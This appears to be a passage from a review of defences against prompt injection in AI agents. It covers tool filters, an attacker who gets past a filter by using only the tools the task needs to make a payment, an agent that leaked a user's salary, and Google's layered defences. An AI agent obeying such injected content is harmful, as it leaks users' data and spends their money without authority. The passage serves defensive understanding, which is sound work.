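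Strict limits can also make an agent less useful. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that selects the tools for a task in advance and blocks all others. Attack success fell to 0.8 percent, but utility under attack was 19 percent, compared with 64 percent without a defence. They suspect that the filter blocked tools the agent needed. Zhu and colleagues add that an attacker can get around such a filter by using only the tools the user's task requires, as in the payment of 1,940 euros.

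### Containment in practice

Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can in practice be contained but not solved. In their view, even the strongest designs only control what an agent does with data and don't stop the model from confusing data with instructions. Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet.

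A firm can still prevent some losses by restricting what the agent has access to. According to Damianakis and Psounis, practitioners work on the assumption that an agent is unsafe, however its model behaves, once it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The GitHub agent that leaked its user's salary had all three. Removing any one of them would have prevented that leak but made the agent less useful.

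In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a member of Google's security team similarly writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google uses several layers of defence in its office products. Fixed rules require user confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools the agent may use in sequence. Google also uses classifiers and prompted language models, and trains Gemini to ignore commands in data.

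Google's engineers can block a newly discovered attack by editing a rule, which is faster than retraining a classifier or Gemini. Meanwhile, Google generates variants of the attack, trains its classifiers on some of them and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the changed defence. Gavish reports that training Gemini made attacks succeed less often without making the model less efficient, but gives no figures.

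Google also sorts each newly found weakness by technique and impact before assigning it to a team. Such records matter for a layered defence because a second layer helps only if it stops attacks that the first misses. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier and PromptArmor each let three of the 40 attacks through. Using both could have stopped all 40 if they missed entirely different attacks, but would have stopped no more than either alone if they missed the same three.
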